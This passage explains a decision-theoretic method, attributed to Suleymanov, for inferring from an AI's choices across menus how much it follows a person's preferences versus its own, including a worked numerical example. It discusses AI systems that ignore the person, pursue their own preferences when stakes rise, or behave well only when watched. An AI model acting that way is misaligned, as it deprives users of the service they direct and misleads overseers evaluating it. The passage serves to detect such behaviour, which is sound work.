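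The larger menu alone would not be enough, because an AI that ignored the person and liked all three services equally would also choose each one a third of the time. The smaller menu distinguishes the two explanations, because the indifferent AI would choose the private service 50% of the time instead of 46.7%. Removing the standard service instead would not help, since the AI would choose private and fast equally often under either explanation. The theory assumes that the observer knows the probabilities exactly. In practice, it would take roughly a thousand choices from the smaller menu to tell 46.7% from 50% with reasonable confidence.

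If the observer sees only the AI's choices, swapping u with v and α with 1 − α leaves every probability unchanged. Suleymanov shows that, apart from this swap, an observer can nearly always recover u, v and α if there are at least four options and the AI's odds of choosing one option over another vary between menus. The observer sets the utility of one option to 1 and tracks how its odds against a second option change as two others enter and leave the menu. These changes give a cubic equation, and two of its solutions are the person's and the AI's utilities for the second option.

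In another of Suleymanov's examples, the solutions are 2, 0.8 and about 1.34. If the true pair is 2 and 0.8, α is 3/4 or 1/4. If it is 2 and 1.34, α is about 0.41 or 0.59. The remaining pair gives an impossible value of α. The same calculation for a third option gives four possible values, 3/4, 1/4, about 0.06 and about 0.94. Only 3/4 and 1/4 appear in both calculations, so the true pair is 2 and 0.8.

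The observer now knows both sets of preferences and how much they differ, but not which set is the person's. This resembles the problem of unknown task goals, where the learner could see a total but not how to divide it. Seeing the person choose for themselves would show which set is theirs. Suleymanov also suggests comparing an AI's compliance in the laboratory with its compliance in ordinary use, to detect one that behaves well only when watched.

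If the odds never change between menus, an observer who can't see the person's choices can't tell whether the AI shares the person's preferences, always defers to the person or ignores them completely. An AI that ignores the person passes this consistency test. One that follows the person 90% of the time and otherwise pursues different preferences fails it, so a developer who selected only for consistency would pick the AI that ignores the person.

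The model assumes that α is the same for every menu, but a real assistant might follow the person's preferences when little is at stake and its own when the stakes are higher. An observer who can see the person's choices can test the assumption by calculating α from several pairs of menus. If the assumption holds, every pair should give the same value.
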